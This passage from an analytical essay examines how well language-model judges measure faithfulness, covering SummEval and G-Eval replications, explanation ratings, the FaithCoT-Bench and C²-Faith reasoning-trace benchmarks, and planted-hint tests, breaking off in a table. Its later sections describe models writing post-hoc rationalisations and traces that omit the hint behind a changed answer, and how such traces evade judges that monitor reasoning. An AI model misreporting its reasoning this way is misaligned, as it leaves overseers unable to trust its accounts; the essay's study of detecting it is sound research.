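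Another reason for caution is that Chiang and Lee couldn't reproduce G-Eval's published correlations when they ran its released code on the GPT-4 responses that Liu and colleagues had released with it. The Kendall correlation for consistency was 0.419 instead of 0.425, a difference half as large as the apparent benefit of the evaluation steps. For relevance it was 0.409 instead of 0.433, a difference four times as large as the apparent benefit. Chiang and Lee also found that the released fluency result came from a prompt without evaluation steps, although the prompts for the other three qualities included them.

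### Why weighting lowered Kendall's correlation

Removing the probability weighting lowered the Spearman correlation slightly but raised the Kendall correlation from 0.425 to 0.459. Liu and colleagues attribute the rise to ties, since two summaries with the same whole-number score can't be ranked in the wrong order.

Ties in the human ratings matter too, and consistency has a great many of them. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that 89% of the human consistency ratings in SummEval are 5s. Suppose people give five summaries 5, 5, 5, 5 and 2. A judge that gives 5, 5, 5, 5 and 3 has a *τ*_b of 1. With weighting, the same judge might give 4.9, 4.8, 4.7, 4.6 and 3.1. It still puts the bad summary last, but it now separates six pairs that people had tied, so

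*τ*_b = 4 / √(10 × 4) = 0.63

Spearman's correlation also falls, to 0.71, so it is not a neutral way to judge the weighting here, although Liu and colleagues prefer it. Weighting raised it slightly on the real data, so the extra decimals probably put some other pairs in a better order. Human ratings of 5 and 5 can't show whether the difference between 4.9 and 4.6 is meaningful.

The skewed ratings also limit what any correlation on this benchmark can show, because the correlation depends largely on the one rating in nine that isn't a 5. Judges in the same study differed widely in severity. Mistral-v3 gave a 5 for consistency 97% of the time, and Gemini-Pro did so 18% of the time. Adding four scored examples to the prompt raised Gemini-Flash's share of 5s from 39% to 80% and its average score from about 4.1 to 4.7, the same as the human average. The examples corrected the judge's severity,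 but the matching average doesn't show that it marked down the right summaries.

### Later tests of the same parts

Chiang and Lee repeated the test of the evaluation steps with a 2023 version of ChatGPT, and also varied how the judge had to answer. Their results for consistency were:

| Form of answer | Pearson | Kendall |
|---|---|---|
| Score only, with evaluation steps | 0.370 | 0.286 |
| Score only, no steps | 0.328 | 0.185 |
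| Free text, no steps | 0.476 | 0.334 |
| Rate, then explain, no steps | 0.473 | 0.337 |
| Analyse, then rate, no steps | 0.537 | 0.340 |

They calculated the Pearson correlations over all 1,600 summaries at once, so these aren't comparable with G-Eval's 0.507.

The steps improved agreement with human ratings on consistency but reduced it on fluency, where the Pearson correlation fell from 0.361 to 0.319. Both differences were statistically significant. The correlation also fell for the groundedness of dialogue replies, from 0.358 to 0.311, so the steps had opposite effects on consistency and groundedness, the two criteria closest to source faithfulness. *Calibrating LLM-Based Evaluator* (2023) reports a Spearman correlation for consistency of 0.495 with steps and 0.500 without, and an average over the four qualities of 0.523 either way. Its explanation is that the steps only clarify a criterion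 already in the prompt, because scoring a text doesn't take a chain of deductions as solving a mathematics problem does.

The form of the answer mattered more. Just letting the judge answer in free text raised the Pearson correlation from 0.328 to 0.476, and asking for an explanation after the score worked about as well. The judge usually didn't reason before scoring in either form, so such reasoning can't explain all of the improvement. Chiang and Lee suggest that a judge that has to explain its score gives scores that are easier to justify, which tend to be closer to human ones. Asking for analysis before the score gives the highest Pearson correlation, but the three forms have almost equal Kendall correlations.

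G-Eval's form was also sensitive to details unrelated to the summaries. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.3 reduced its correlation with human ratings of consistency from 0.370 to 0.290. Adding an opening instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless reduced it to 0.206. When the judge wrote an analysis before the score, the correlation under that instruction was still 0.493.

The best later evidence on probability weighting comes from *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025). The study gave four judges pairs of replies, with the better reply known from human preferences, and compared the weighted average with the single most likely score. The average was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons. When GPT-4o scored each reply separately from 1 to 9, without reasoning first, accuracy on one benchmark was 88.0% with the average and 84.0%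 with the most likely score.

Wang and colleagues' analysis of ties is better evidence than SummEval on whether the decimals in a weighted average carry information. GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 17% of pairs, and on those pairs the weighted average picked the better reply 72% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Extending the scale to 99 points raised the share of ties to 20%. The decimals therefore carry information, at least about which of two replies people prefer, but the study didn't test faithfulness.

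Wang and colleagues also found that reasoning before scoring usually made the weighted average worse. When Llama-3.1-8B scored each reply separately, accuracy on the same benchmark was 79.3% without reasoning and 72.7% with it. The apparent conflict with Chiang and Lee may come partly from how the two studies used reasoning, though their tasks and models also differed. Chiang and Lee sampled 20 answers for each summary, each with its own analysis, and averaged the scores. Wang and colleagues had the judge write one explanation, choosing the most likely token at each step. A single explanation steers the judge toward scores that fit it, and the spread of GPT-4o's scores fell by more than half.

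### Where agreement on source faithfulness stands

*Are Large Language Models Reliable Judges?* (Fu, Laskar and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4's faithfulness scores barely correlated with human labels (Pearson 0.09, Spearman 0.06) after controlling for the model that wrote each summary and the news collection it came from. TheTEST data came from FRANK, a benchmark with 2,250 human judgements of errors in summaries from nine models. The controls matter because some models and news collections produce far more errors than others, so a judge can correlate with people by recognising the kind of summary without finding the error in it.

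The study's prompt was much less detailed than G-Eval's. It didn't define faithfulness, and its only example was a faithful summary that scored 5. Some of the results are also hard to explain. For one type of error, GPT-3.5's scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.37 with the human labels but a Pearson correlation of 0.03. The study is weak evidence that GPT-4 couldn't detect errors, but the objection to uncontrolled correlations is sound.

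The objection partly applies to G-Eval's results. Correlating scores within each article removes differences between articles, but not differences between the systems that wrote the summaries. Some of SummEval's systems are extractive, meaning they copy sentences from the article, and copied sentences are rarely unfaithful. Part of a judge's correlation with human ratings of consistency could therefore come from rewarding copying.

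Newer judges agree better with human ratings. *Rating Roulette* (2025) tested several on SummaC, a collection of datasets with human labels for whether a summary is consistent with its source, and took the majority verdict from three runs of each judge. Qwen 3, which was not trained specifically for this task, significantly outperformed two earlier detectors that were. DeepSeek-R1 performed about as well as the detectors, and Llama 3.1 did very badly. Results for the same judge varied greatly between datasets.

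*A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (2026) compares seven models with human fact-checkers on 120 conversation summaries. DeepSeek-V3.2 agreed closely with the fact-checkers on both parts of the task, matching and verification. GPT-4o, the previous best judge, scored 0.935 on matching but only 0.774 on verification.

Results for one kind of text don't carry over to another. *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?* (2025) applies G-Eval to software tasks. G-Eval's Spearman correlation with human scores was 0.69 for translating code between programming languages and 0.23 for summarising code in words. On the summaries, older automatic metrics beat all the language-model judges. Of these tasks, summarising code is the most like explaining how a model works.

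Even results on the same benchmark can be hard to compare. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) still uses SummEval, with 17 open-weight models rating its 1,600 summaries again. But *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) shows that researchers often give judges a different task from the human raters'. The raters saw five summaries at once and used a scale of 1 to 5, while judges usually score one summary at a time or compare two, sometimes on a scale of 1 to 3 or 1 to 100. Of three papers that scored fluency, only one used the raters' definition, and its prompt also confused poor writing with disfluency, a speech disorder. A low correlation could therefore come from the judge or from the difference in task.

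The best judges in these studies match or beat specialised detectors on ordinary summaries, but they still make enough errors to matter. For example, Qwen3-32B disagreed with Zhang and colleagues' labels on at least one sentence in ten. None of the judges is among the strongest models of late 2026, and newer, larger models have generally done better, so these results probably understate what current models can do.

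### When people rate explanations

Explanations of a model's answers are a harder case, because a rater usually has no document to check their faithfulness against. In *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?*, Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) studied how compressing a model by storing its weights less precisely affects its explanations. They tested three sizes of the Qwen2.5 model, each at full precision and in three compressed versions, for a total of 12 versions. Each version had to decide whether one sentence follows from another and explain its answer. Forty-eight people rated samples of the explanations from 1 to 5 for trustworthiness and coherence, and three language-model judges rated explanations from the same set.

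On trustworthiness, two of the judges, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, ranked the 12 versions almost identically (Spearman correlation 0.938). The third, Gemma3-27B, agreed with neither. No judge's scores correlated significantly with people's. DeepSeek-R1's had the highest correlation (Pearson 0.507, p = 0.093).

With only 12 averages to compare, a non-significant correlation doesn't rule out a relationship, and the 95% interval around 0.507 runs from about −0.09 to 0.84. The published averages give a better reason to doubt the judges. People and both judges gave the same compressed version the lowest trustworthiness score. Without that version, DeepSeek-R1's correlation with people drops from 0.51 to about −0.25, while its Pearson correlation with GPT-OSS-120B rises from 0.86 to 0.95. The judges could recognise the worst explanations, but among the rest they agreed with each other about differences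 that the human ratings didn't reflect.

Disagreement among the human raters doesn't explain this well, since their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.71. The narrow range of the judge's scores may be part of the reason. DeepSeek-R1 gave 11 of the 12 versions an average between 4.7 and 5, while people's averages for all 12 were between 2.5 and 3.6. Wang and colleagues suggest that the versions differed only subtly and that the judges fell back on surface features such as fluency and length.

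They also asked for a second kind of explanation, a slightly edited input that would change the model's answer. For these explanations, even DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B no longer agreed with each other, so agreement between judges on one kind of explanation did not predict agreement on the other. All three judges' scores correlated weakly or negatively with human ratings.

It is also unclear whether agreeing with the human ratings would show that a judge can measure faithfulness. Wang and colleagues tested faithfulness by planting a hint in the prompt, such as a suggested answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, they checked whether the explanation mentioned it. Across the 12 versions, the share of explanations that passed this test correlated only weakly with people's trust ratings (about 0.15) and with DeepSeek-R1's (0.12). Twelve versions are too few to rule out a stronger relationship,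 but these correlations don't suggest that either set of ratings tracked faithfulness to the model.

### Sound inferences and familiar words

Human and judge scores can also disagree because they rest on different definitions of "faithful". In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) had five models interpret excerpts from interviews with mathematics teachers. The models were told to state in one sentence what the speaker was trying to express, without repeating the speaker's wording. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored the interpretations with a ready-made faithfulness metric from Amazon, which measures whether a response stays grounded in the context. Trained raters, who could read the whole transcript, scored 60 of the interpretations for accuracy, nuance and coherence.

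Han and colleagues then looked at the cases where the judge and the human raters differed most. In one, a speaker said, "Right, right, oh my god, that's a lot", and a model wrote that the interviewer was astonished. The raters gave this an average of 4.89 out of 5, while the judge gave it the equivalent of 2 for introducing information "not explicitly stated". In another, a speaker said little more than "for math teacher. Yeah, okay", and a model wrote that the speaker was describing extensive experience as an educator. The raters gave this 2.22, and the judge gave it full marks.

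The disagreement in the astonishment case arises partly because the rubrics differ. The judge's metric forbids unsupported additions, while the raters' rubric rewards capturing what the speaker meant, and any interpretation has to add something. The teacher case reflects worse on the judge, because "extensive experience" appears to be the kind of addition its own metric forbids. Han and colleagues conclude that the judge penalised reasonable inference and over-rewarded overlap with the topic of the original. They chose these examples because the disagreement was extreme, so the examples don't show how often it happens.

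At the model level, the judge's faithfulness scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.21 with human ratings of accuracy and 0.90 with human ratings of coherence. We would expect this pattern if the metric measured how well an interpretation reads. But Han and colleagues calculated 20 such correlations with only five models, so one or two could easily be high by chance. The judge's own coherence metric gave 59 of the 60 interpretations full marks, so it could barely distinguish between them at the level of individual excerpts.

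### A high correlation without many people

Bhatia and colleagues report a much higher correlation, 0.92, in support of their automatic metric for explanation faithfulness. They told five language models to act as expert human annotators and score 100 explanations from 0 to 10, then compared the average of those scores with the metric. The 0.92 therefore measures agreement between language-model judges and another automatic measure, not agreement with human ratings.

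The human evidence is a small, informal study, and the paper prints three examples from it. People scored these explanations 10.0, 7.24 and 3.30, and the language-model judges scored them 9.55, 6.90 and 2.15. Both sets of scores put the explanations in the same order, but with three items that would happen by chance one time in six.

Their other checks don't settle whether the metric measures faithfulness. Their method's explanations had a correlation of 0.89 with the explained model's own reasoning trace, but that trace may itself be unfaithful. Their metric's score fell when they deliberately damaged good explanations, which shows that it responds to the faults they chose to introduce. The judges and the metric could both be right about faithfulness, or they could both reward a clear causal story, since the judges' rubric gives four of its ten points for a plausible mechanism.

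### From agreement to accuracy

How much a judge's agreement with people reveals about its accuracy depends on how accurate the people are. Let *h* be the correlation between human ratings and true faithfulness, and *g* the correlation between the judge's scores and the human ratings. The judge's own correlation with true faithfulness must then lie between

*gh* − √((1 − *g*²)(1 − *h*²)) and *gh* + √((1 − *g*²)(1 − *h*²))

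This holds for any three sets of scores, using Pearson's correlation. Some examples:

| Humans with the truth (*h*) | Judge with humans (*g*) | Judge with the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.62 to 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.07 to 0.83 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | −0.15 to 0.69 |
| 0 | 0.9 | −0.44 to 0.44 |

For faithfulness to the source, *h* can be high, because careful raters with the document can find most unsupported claims. High agreement with those raters is then good evidence that the judge finds them too. A correlation of about 0.5, like G-Eval's, could come from a good judge or a nearly useless one.

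For faithfulness to the model, *h* may be close to zero when raters see only the text. Levy and colleagues asked readers which earlier sentence in a reasoning trace affected a later one, and the readers did little better than guessing. A judge could have a correlation of 0.9 with such raters without measuring faithfulness. It would still be useful to a bank that wants to predict how applicants will react to its letters, because for that purpose the bank needs to know the raters' impressions.

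Collecting more ratings of the same kind would measure *g* more precisely, but it wouldn't raise *h*. Giving the raters the engineers' log would.

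## Reasoning traces with labelled and planted faults

Two benchmarks use reasoning traces to test whether a judge notices particular faults, which ratings of a whole explanation don't show. For FaithCoT-Bench, experts marked the traces they considered unfaithful and the steps responsible. For C²-Faith, researchers started with sound traces and planted the faults themselves, so they know where each one is.

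### How the experts labelled traces

Shen and colleagues built FaithCoT-Bench from logic puzzles (LogicQA), questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), algebra word problems (AQuA) and the biomedical part of a very difficult exam (HLE-Bio). Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered the questions, producing over 1,000 traces.

Two experts in language-model reasoning independently labelled every trace. They then discussed the traces they disagreed on or were unsure about, checked each other's labels, and discarded any trace they still couldn't agree on. Their final kappa was between 0.81 and 0.97, depending on the domain. The discussion and discarding must have raised the kappa, so it doesn't measure how often two experts working alone would agree.

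The labels distinguish two causes of unfaithfulness. In post-hoc reasoning, the model settles on an answer and then writes steps to justify it. In a spurious reasoning chain, the steps look coherent but don't really connect the question to the answer. The annotators identified them by eight signs in the text:

| Cause | Share of unfaithful traces | Visible signs |
|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc reasoning | 42% | Arguing mainly for the chosen option; barely analysing the rejected ones; altering earlier conclusions to fit the answer; sounding confident without support |
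| Spurious reasoning chain | 58% | Skipping essential steps; reversing a conclusion without explanation; giving weak or irrelevant reasons; reasoning that is mostly incoherent |

Skipped steps were the most common sign (24%), followed by one-sided argument (20%).

Some labels are debatable. In one example, the question is what the word "coma" originally stood for. According to the trace, the word comes from the Greek for deep sleep and has kept that meaning, and the final answer is that it never stood for anything. The annotators marked this trace unfaithful for overturning its earlier reasoning without explanation, but none of its steps contradicts an earlier one.

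### Judging each step or the whole trace

Shen and colleagues compared eleven ways of detecting the unfaithful traces. One guesses at random and another measures how fluent the text is. Five make a change, such as deleting a step or adding a mistake, and check whether the answer changes. Two use the explained model's token probabilities. The last two are language-model judges. The step judge looks for errors in each step, and the whole-trace judge decides whether the trace reflects how the explained model reached its answer. The paper doesn't name the model behind either judge.

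Each cell in the table gives F1 scores out of 100 for the step judge, the whole-trace judge and the best of the other nine methods, in that order.

| Traces from | LogicQA | TruthfulQA | AQuA | HLE-Bio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 59.4 / 77.7 / 52.6 | 67.3 / 69.7 / 60.7 | 70.3 / 67.8 / 66.7 | 69.2 / 79.2 / 76.2 |
| Qwen2.5 | 51.2 / 64.6 / 49.1 | 59.6 / 76.1 / 57.8 | 72.3 / 73.3 / 59.2 | 62.9 / 69.2 / 55.8 |
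| GPT-4o-mini | 59.0 / 71.2 / 45.6 | 53.4 / 52.6 / 45.5 | 46.3 / 54.5 / 44.4 | 47.0 / 50.6 / 40.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 42.5 / 54.7 / 43.8 | 38.8 / 50.9 / 46.9 | 37.5 / 41.6 / 40.0 | 36.7 / 42.5 / 66.7 |

The whole-trace judge beats the step judge in 14 of the 16 cells. Shen and colleagues attribute this to the difference between reasoning errors and unfaithfulness. If a model reasoned badly, a faithful trace will include the bad step, but a step judge will penalise the trace for it.

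The published accuracy, F1 and kappa for Llama's LogicQA traces support this explanation. They imply that the step judge flagged about 91% of the unfaithful traces but also about 70% of the faithful ones, as it would if one doubtful step were enough for it to flag a whole trace.

The F1 gap on those same traces, 77.7 to 59.4, is probably overstated. With an accuracy of 73.6%, an F1 of 77.7 is possible only if correct positive verdicts make up 46% of all traces, but the results for the other methods imply that only about 38% are unfaithful. The figures fit if this F1 measures how well the judge found *faithful* traces. Its F1 for unfaithful traces would then be about 68, giving it a lead of 8 points instead of 18.

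The paper's text says the step judge consistently does worse, and doesn't discuss the two exceptions. For GPT-4o-mini on TruthfulQA, the difference is less than a point. For Llama on AQuA, the step judge has the higher F1, but the whole-trace judge has the higher accuracy (82.0% against 73.7%) and kappa (0.63 against 0.48). The whole-trace judge's figures are also inconsistent, since an accuracy of 82.0% and an F1 of 67.8 can't give a kappa above about 0.57. Judging whole traces probably works better on this benchmark, but the size of the advantage is uncertain.

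Judges also don't always beat other methods. On Gemini's HLE-Bio traces, deleting steps and checking the answer scored 66.7, while the whole-trace judge scored 42.5. That result may rest on very few traces, because on this set the accuracies of all five methods that make changes are multiples of one-fourteenth.

### Are stronger models' traces harder to judge?

The whole-trace judge's F1 falls to 42–55 on Gemini's traces. Shen and colleagues suggest that stronger models write more sophisticated but misleading traces, which would be worrying for anyone planning to monitor future models by reading their reasoning.

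Much of the fall could arise because F1 depends on how common unfaithful traces are. The published LogicQA results imply that about 38% of Llama's traces and 24% of Gemini's are unfaithful. They also imply, with the F1 read as above, that the whole-trace judge caught 75% of Llama's unfaithful traces and wrongly flagged 27% of the faithful ones. If the judge had the same error rates on Gemini's traces, its F1 there would be about 57, compared with the actual 54.7.

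In a later study, *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) had GPT-4o-mini score the benchmark's traces from 0 to 100 for unfaithfulness. They report the AUROC, which doesn't depend on how common unfaithful traces are. It is the chance that a randomly chosen unfaithful trace scores higher than a randomly chosen faithful one, with ties counting as half, so guessing gives 0.5. Among traces that ended in a wrong answer, the AUROC was 0.64 for Gemini's and 0.60 for Llama's, so Gemini's were no harder to judge. All four models in the benchmark are small or old by current standards, so neither study can settle what happens with much stronger ones.

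### The labels favour judges that read text

The judges have an advantage over the other methods because the labels come from signs in the text, and the benchmark's judging prompt describes many of the same signs, such as unexplained changes in the conclusion and missing key steps. A high F1 is therefore partly a result of the judge and the annotators applying similar instructions to the same text.

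Annotators will have passed a rationalisation that has no visible flaw, so a judge that also passes it gets credit, while a test on the explained model that exposes the rationalisation loses points.

One common test tends to disagree with the annotators. It deletes each step in turn and measures how much the probability of the answer changes, assuming that a faithful trace contains steps the model needed. When Angdembay and colleagues compared the stored results of this test with the labels for Llama's and Qwen's traces, the AUROC was 0.35, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing. They suggest that a model that can solve a problem will recover from a missing step, while one that is justifying a fixed answer may not. The test could be at fault, but its low score in Shen and colleagues' comparison can't establish that without independent evidence that the labels are correct.

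Whether the answer is right may also have influenced the labels. Angdembay and colleagues think the annotators could plausibly see this, and predicting "unfaithful" for every wrong answer gives an AUROC of 0.70. Their GPT-4o-mini judge, which didn't receive the correct answers, scored 0.78 overall, 0.83 among traces with correct answers and 0.68 among those with wrong ones. Correctness doesn't vary within either group, so the judge must have picked up something else that the annotators also noticed.

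A detector meant to look beyond the text provides more evidence that the labels reflect the text. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) fed the traces to Qwen3-4B and trained a classifier on its internal activations. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the shares of faithful and unfaithful traces classified correctly, so guessing gives 50%. The classifier scored 64% to 77% across the four domains. A judge built on Qwen2.5-7B, which was not trained on the labels, scored 44% to 67%.

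But Qwen3-4B hadn't written any of the traces, so its activations show only how it processed the text, not what happened inside GPT-4o-mini or Gemini when those models answered. The classifier's success therefore means that many of the labels can be predicted from the text.

Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, avoid this mismatch by tracing computations in Llama 3.1 as it processes its own traces. They report the best results so far on all four sets of questions. However, their scores for a language-model judge are identical to the earlier step judge's, and they omit the whole-trace judge, which had higher accuracy than the new detector on LogicQA (73.6% against 69.0%). The new detector has a higher F1 than the whole-trace judge on the other three sets. Both papers score methods against the annotators'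 labels, so the scores measure only agreement with the annotators, even for a detector with access to the model's computations.

The labels have also changed since the original paper. It analysed 1,183 traces, while the public release that Angdembay and colleagues used has 1,303 with complete labels, but the number of unfaithful traces with correct answers fell from 185 to 107. Correctness and faithfulness still differ about as often, in 30% of traces instead of 32%, but the eleven methods' original scores might change under the new labels.

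### Planting a fault in a sound solution

Researchers who plant a fault in a reasoning trace know that it has one. For *C²-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) started with PRM800K, a collection of 800,000 human labels for individual steps in models' solutions to mathematics problems. They chose 450 solutions in which people had marked every step as correct and useful. Half of these solutions had 13 steps or more.

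For the logic test, the researchers picked one step between 30% and 90% of the way through each solution. A language model rewrote that step so that it no longer followed from the previous steps but still sounded natural. It might change "add 19x" to "subtract 19x". For the completeness test, the researchers randomly deleted 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the middle steps, which gave 1,800 shortened solutions.

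Three judges then did two tasks with the rewritten steps. In the one-step task, the judge received the solution up to and including the rewritten step and assessed whether that step followed. In the whole-solution task, it received all the steps and had to find the first one that didn't follow, or report that there was none. Mittal and Arike repeated both tasks with the original solutions to measure false alarms.

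| | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One-step task** | | | |
| Rewritten steps flagged | 82.7% | 94.7% | 92.0% |
| Sound steps flagged | 11.4% | 29.6% | 10.4% |
| **Whole-solution task** | | | |
| Faulty solutions flagged | 89.3% | 88.4% | 94.2% |
| Exact step found | 57.6% | 55.8% | 68.0% |
| Sound solutions flagged | 54.9% | 49.3% | 40.4% |

DeepSeek-V3.1 caught the most rewritten steps, so it would have ranked first on a benchmark with only faulty steps. But it also flagged nearly three times as many sound steps as either of the other judges. When the judges are ranked by the share of rewritten steps they caught minus the share of sound steps they flagged, o4-mini comes first and DeepSeek-V3.1 last.

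Combining the judges doesn't easily solve the problem. Mittal and Arike observe that the three judges tend to miss different faults and together could catch more than 98% of the rewritten steps. But DeepSeek-V3.1 alone wrongly flags 29.6% of sound steps, so if a flag from any one judge counts, the combination will wrongly flag at least that many.

Locating the fault was much harder than detecting that a solution contained one. Even o4-mini identified the right step in only 68.0% of faulty solutions. When the judges did flag a solution, they placed the fault within one step of its true position about three-quarters of the time, and when they were wrong they tended to choose too early a step. That is accurate enough to direct a human reviewer to the right part of a solution, but not to correct or penalise a single step automatically.

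False alarms are a bigger practical problem. If one solution in ten contains a fault, only about one in five of the solutions o4-mini flags will be faulty, because it flags 40.4% of sound solutions as well as 94.2% of faulty ones.

The prompts may cause some of these false alarms. The printed prompts for both tasks include the steps but not the mathematics problem. A sound step that uses a number from the problem could therefore seem unsupported, and the one-step prompt requires all the necessary information to be in the previous steps. Early steps are the most likely to draw on the problem directly, which might also help explain why judges place faults too early. Adding the problem to the prompts would be an easy way to test this.

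### What happens when a judge checks every step

In the one-step task, the judge is given the step to check. Someone auditing a real trace doesn't know which step to check and would have to run the judge on every one. If errors were independent across steps, o4-mini's false-positive rate of 10.4% per step would produce at least one false alarm in about 76% of sound 13-step solutions.

The judges raise fewer false alarms when they read a whole solution at once than they would if they checked every step. Reading whole solutions, o4-mini flagged 40.4% of the sound ones, GPT-4.1 flagged 54.9% and DeepSeek-V3.1 flagged 49.3%. Checking every step would raise the rate to about 79% for GPT-4.1 and 99% for DeepSeek-V3.1.

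The extra false alarms bring little benefit. Even if checking every step caught all the faulty solutions, o4-mini's detection rate would be only 24 percentage points above its false-alarm rate, compared with 54 points when it read the whole solution.

The calculation is rough. Mittal and Arike measured the false-positive rate only on steps from the middle of solutions, and real false alarms may cluster in fewer solutions. A judge reading the whole solution at once may also be more lenient, or use later steps to interpret earlier ones. Still, the result agrees with the FaithCoT-Bench comparison, where the step judge flagged most of the faithful traces. Step-by-step judging is more useful for locating a fault that other evidence already suggests than for deciding which traces to trust.

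### Judges overlook missing steps

For the shortened solutions, the judges scored coverage on the 0-to-4 scale from *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. GPT-4.1 also gave each shortened solution a reference score, using the original solution and a list of the deleted steps in addition to the shortened one. The table gives average scores.

| Middle steps deleted | Reference | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | o4-mini |
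|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.47 | 3.82 | 3.90 | 3.75 |
| 30% | 3.06 | 3.74 | 3.86 | 3.63 |
| 50% | 2.44 | 3.39 | 3.67 | 3.26 |
| 70% | 2.17 | 2.95 | 3.29 | 2.91 |

At the 70% level, a 13-step solution loses six of its steps, yet the judges still gave scores of about 3, the score for a solution with most of the relevant steps present. They were also poor at telling which solutions had lost the most. At the 70% level, the Spearman correlation between their scores and the reference scores was 0.33 for GPT-4.1 and o4-mini and 0.15 for DeepSeek-V3.1. At the 10% level, DeepSeek-V3.1's correlation was roughly zero.

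GPT-4.1's two sets of scores are especially informative because they come from the same model and rubric. It gave the most heavily cut solutions an average of 2.95 without the originals and 2.17 with them. So at least part of the leniency comes from missing information, as it does when the bank's judge has no log of reruns. The difference doesn't prove that 2.17 is right. Showing a judge a list of deleted steps may lower its score even if a reader could easily fill them in, and there are no human scores to check the reference scores against.

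Other studies also find that judges are bad at noticing what isn't there:

- Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, tested four small and medium-sized open-weight judges on school mathematics. They passed 78% to 99% of solutions with a required step deleted. The largest, Gemma 4 26B, flagged 29.3% of solutions with an invented fact but only 4.7% of those with a deleted step.
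- In a different task, checking lists of acceptable answers, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, found that models detected planted extra items six to seven times as often as planted omissions.
- *LogicGraph* (2026) describes a proof that derives "controlled" from "operational" and "dispensers" without citing the rule that connects them. A formal checker rejected the step, but the language-model judges accepted it.

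An invented fact appears in the text, where the judge can check it. To detect a missing step, the judge has to work out what the full argument should have been and compare it with the text. A capable judge may fill in the step so easily that it fails to detect the omission.

Passing such a solution isn't always a mistake. Madiraju asked the judges whether the answer followed, not whether every step was present, and a reader can often infer a deleted step from the rest. But skipped steps were the most common sign of unfaithfulness in FaithCoT-Bench, so a rubric for reasoning traces needs to specify which gaps count. It could have the judge list the steps a full solution needs before reading the trace, then look for each of them.

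### Newer judges

The judges in C²-Faith are from 2025, and the 2026 studies that reran judges on FaithCoT-Bench used small or older models instead of the latest ones. The closest recent evidence comes from Hard2Verify, a benchmark of 200 solutions to advanced competition problems in which people labelled each step right or wrong. *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports a balanced F1 for each judge, which is high only if the judge both catches faulty steps and passes sound ones.

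On Hard2Verify, GPT-5.4 had a balanced F1 of 83.9, about ten points ahead of the next best single judge, Claude Opus 4.6, at 73.7. Opus 4.6 caught only 62.5% of the faulty steps, and its balanced F1 implies that it wrongly flagged about 10% of the sound ones. That is roughly the same as o4-mini's rate in C²-Faith, though the two aren't directly comparable because Hard2Verify has harder mathematics and natural errors instead of planted ones. The rates suggest that a newer model can still wrongly flag at least one step in most long solutions. GPT-5.4's lead shows that judges differ a great deal, so the C²-Faith figures shouldn't be taken as a limit on what current models can do.

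### A gap in the logic is not a false report

A judge that was better at mathematics would do better on C²-Faith, but it wouldn't necessarily be better at detecting traces that misreport a model's reasoning. The benchmark's prompt defines a step as unfaithful if it doesn't follow logically from the previous ones. A trace that accurately reported a model's real mistake would fail this test, even though it was faithful. Mittal and Arike also planted the faults by editing existing solutions, so no model used the altered steps to reach its answer, and those steps can't be true or false reports of a model's reasoning.

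C²-Faith does not include the opposite case, sound reasoning that may not have produced the answer. In an example from Angdembay and colleagues, Llama 3.1 wrongly chose option E on an algebra problem. When the prompt suggested the correct option, B, the model wrote a coherent derivation of B and never mentioned the suggestion. A judge looking for skipped or illogical steps would have no reason to flag it. The suggestion may not have caused the change of answer, because Llama's answers vary between runs and it solved 59% of such problems when asked again without a hint. Finding out would require many more runs with and without the suggestion.

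## What changes when the judge changes and the text does not

Planted hints are a common way to test reasoning traces. When a model switches to a wrong answer that a hint suggested, a faithful trace should report the hint. The results depend a great deal on who or what judges whether each trace does.

Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, used three classifiers to judge the faithfulness of the same 10,276 traces. The traces came from 12 open-weight models answering 498 exam questions, and in every trace the model had switched to the hinted answer. The first classifier searches for 38 text patterns, such as "the professor suggested". The second runs the same search, then sends traces without a match to three language-model judges, which decide by majority vote. The third is a single judge, Claude Sonnet 4, which answers yes or no.

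The pattern search classified 74.4% of the traces as faithful, the search with the panel 82.6%, and Sonnet 69.7%. The panel reviews only the traces that the search rejected, so adding it can only raise the faithful rate or leave it unchanged. Sampling error explains very little of the 12.9-point gap between the highest and lowest rates, because the 95% interval around each rate is less than two points wide.

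### Mentioning a hint and relying on it

Young attributes the gap to two readings of what counts as acknowledging a hint. The looser reading only requires the trace to mention the hint, while the stricter one requires the hint to appear as a reason for the answer. Suppose a model writes that the professor suggested B, and that after careful analysis of the chemistry it also arrives at B. The pattern search passes the trace because it mentions the professor. Sonnet fails the trace because the reason given for the answer is the model's own analysis.

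Bank B could write, "We noted the postcode. After a full review, we denied the application because income was too low." This letter mentions the postcode but doesn't give it as a reason for the denial, although the engineers' rerun showed that it was one. I think the stricter reading is closer to faithfulness to the model, because a trace that attributes a hinted answer to independent analysis misstates why the answer changed. That argument holds only if the hint caused the switch, and almost any change to a prompt can change an answer.

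The gap varies greatly with the kind of hint:

| Hint | Search and panel | Sonnet | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone suggests an answer (sycophancy) | 97.3% | 53.9% | 0.06 |
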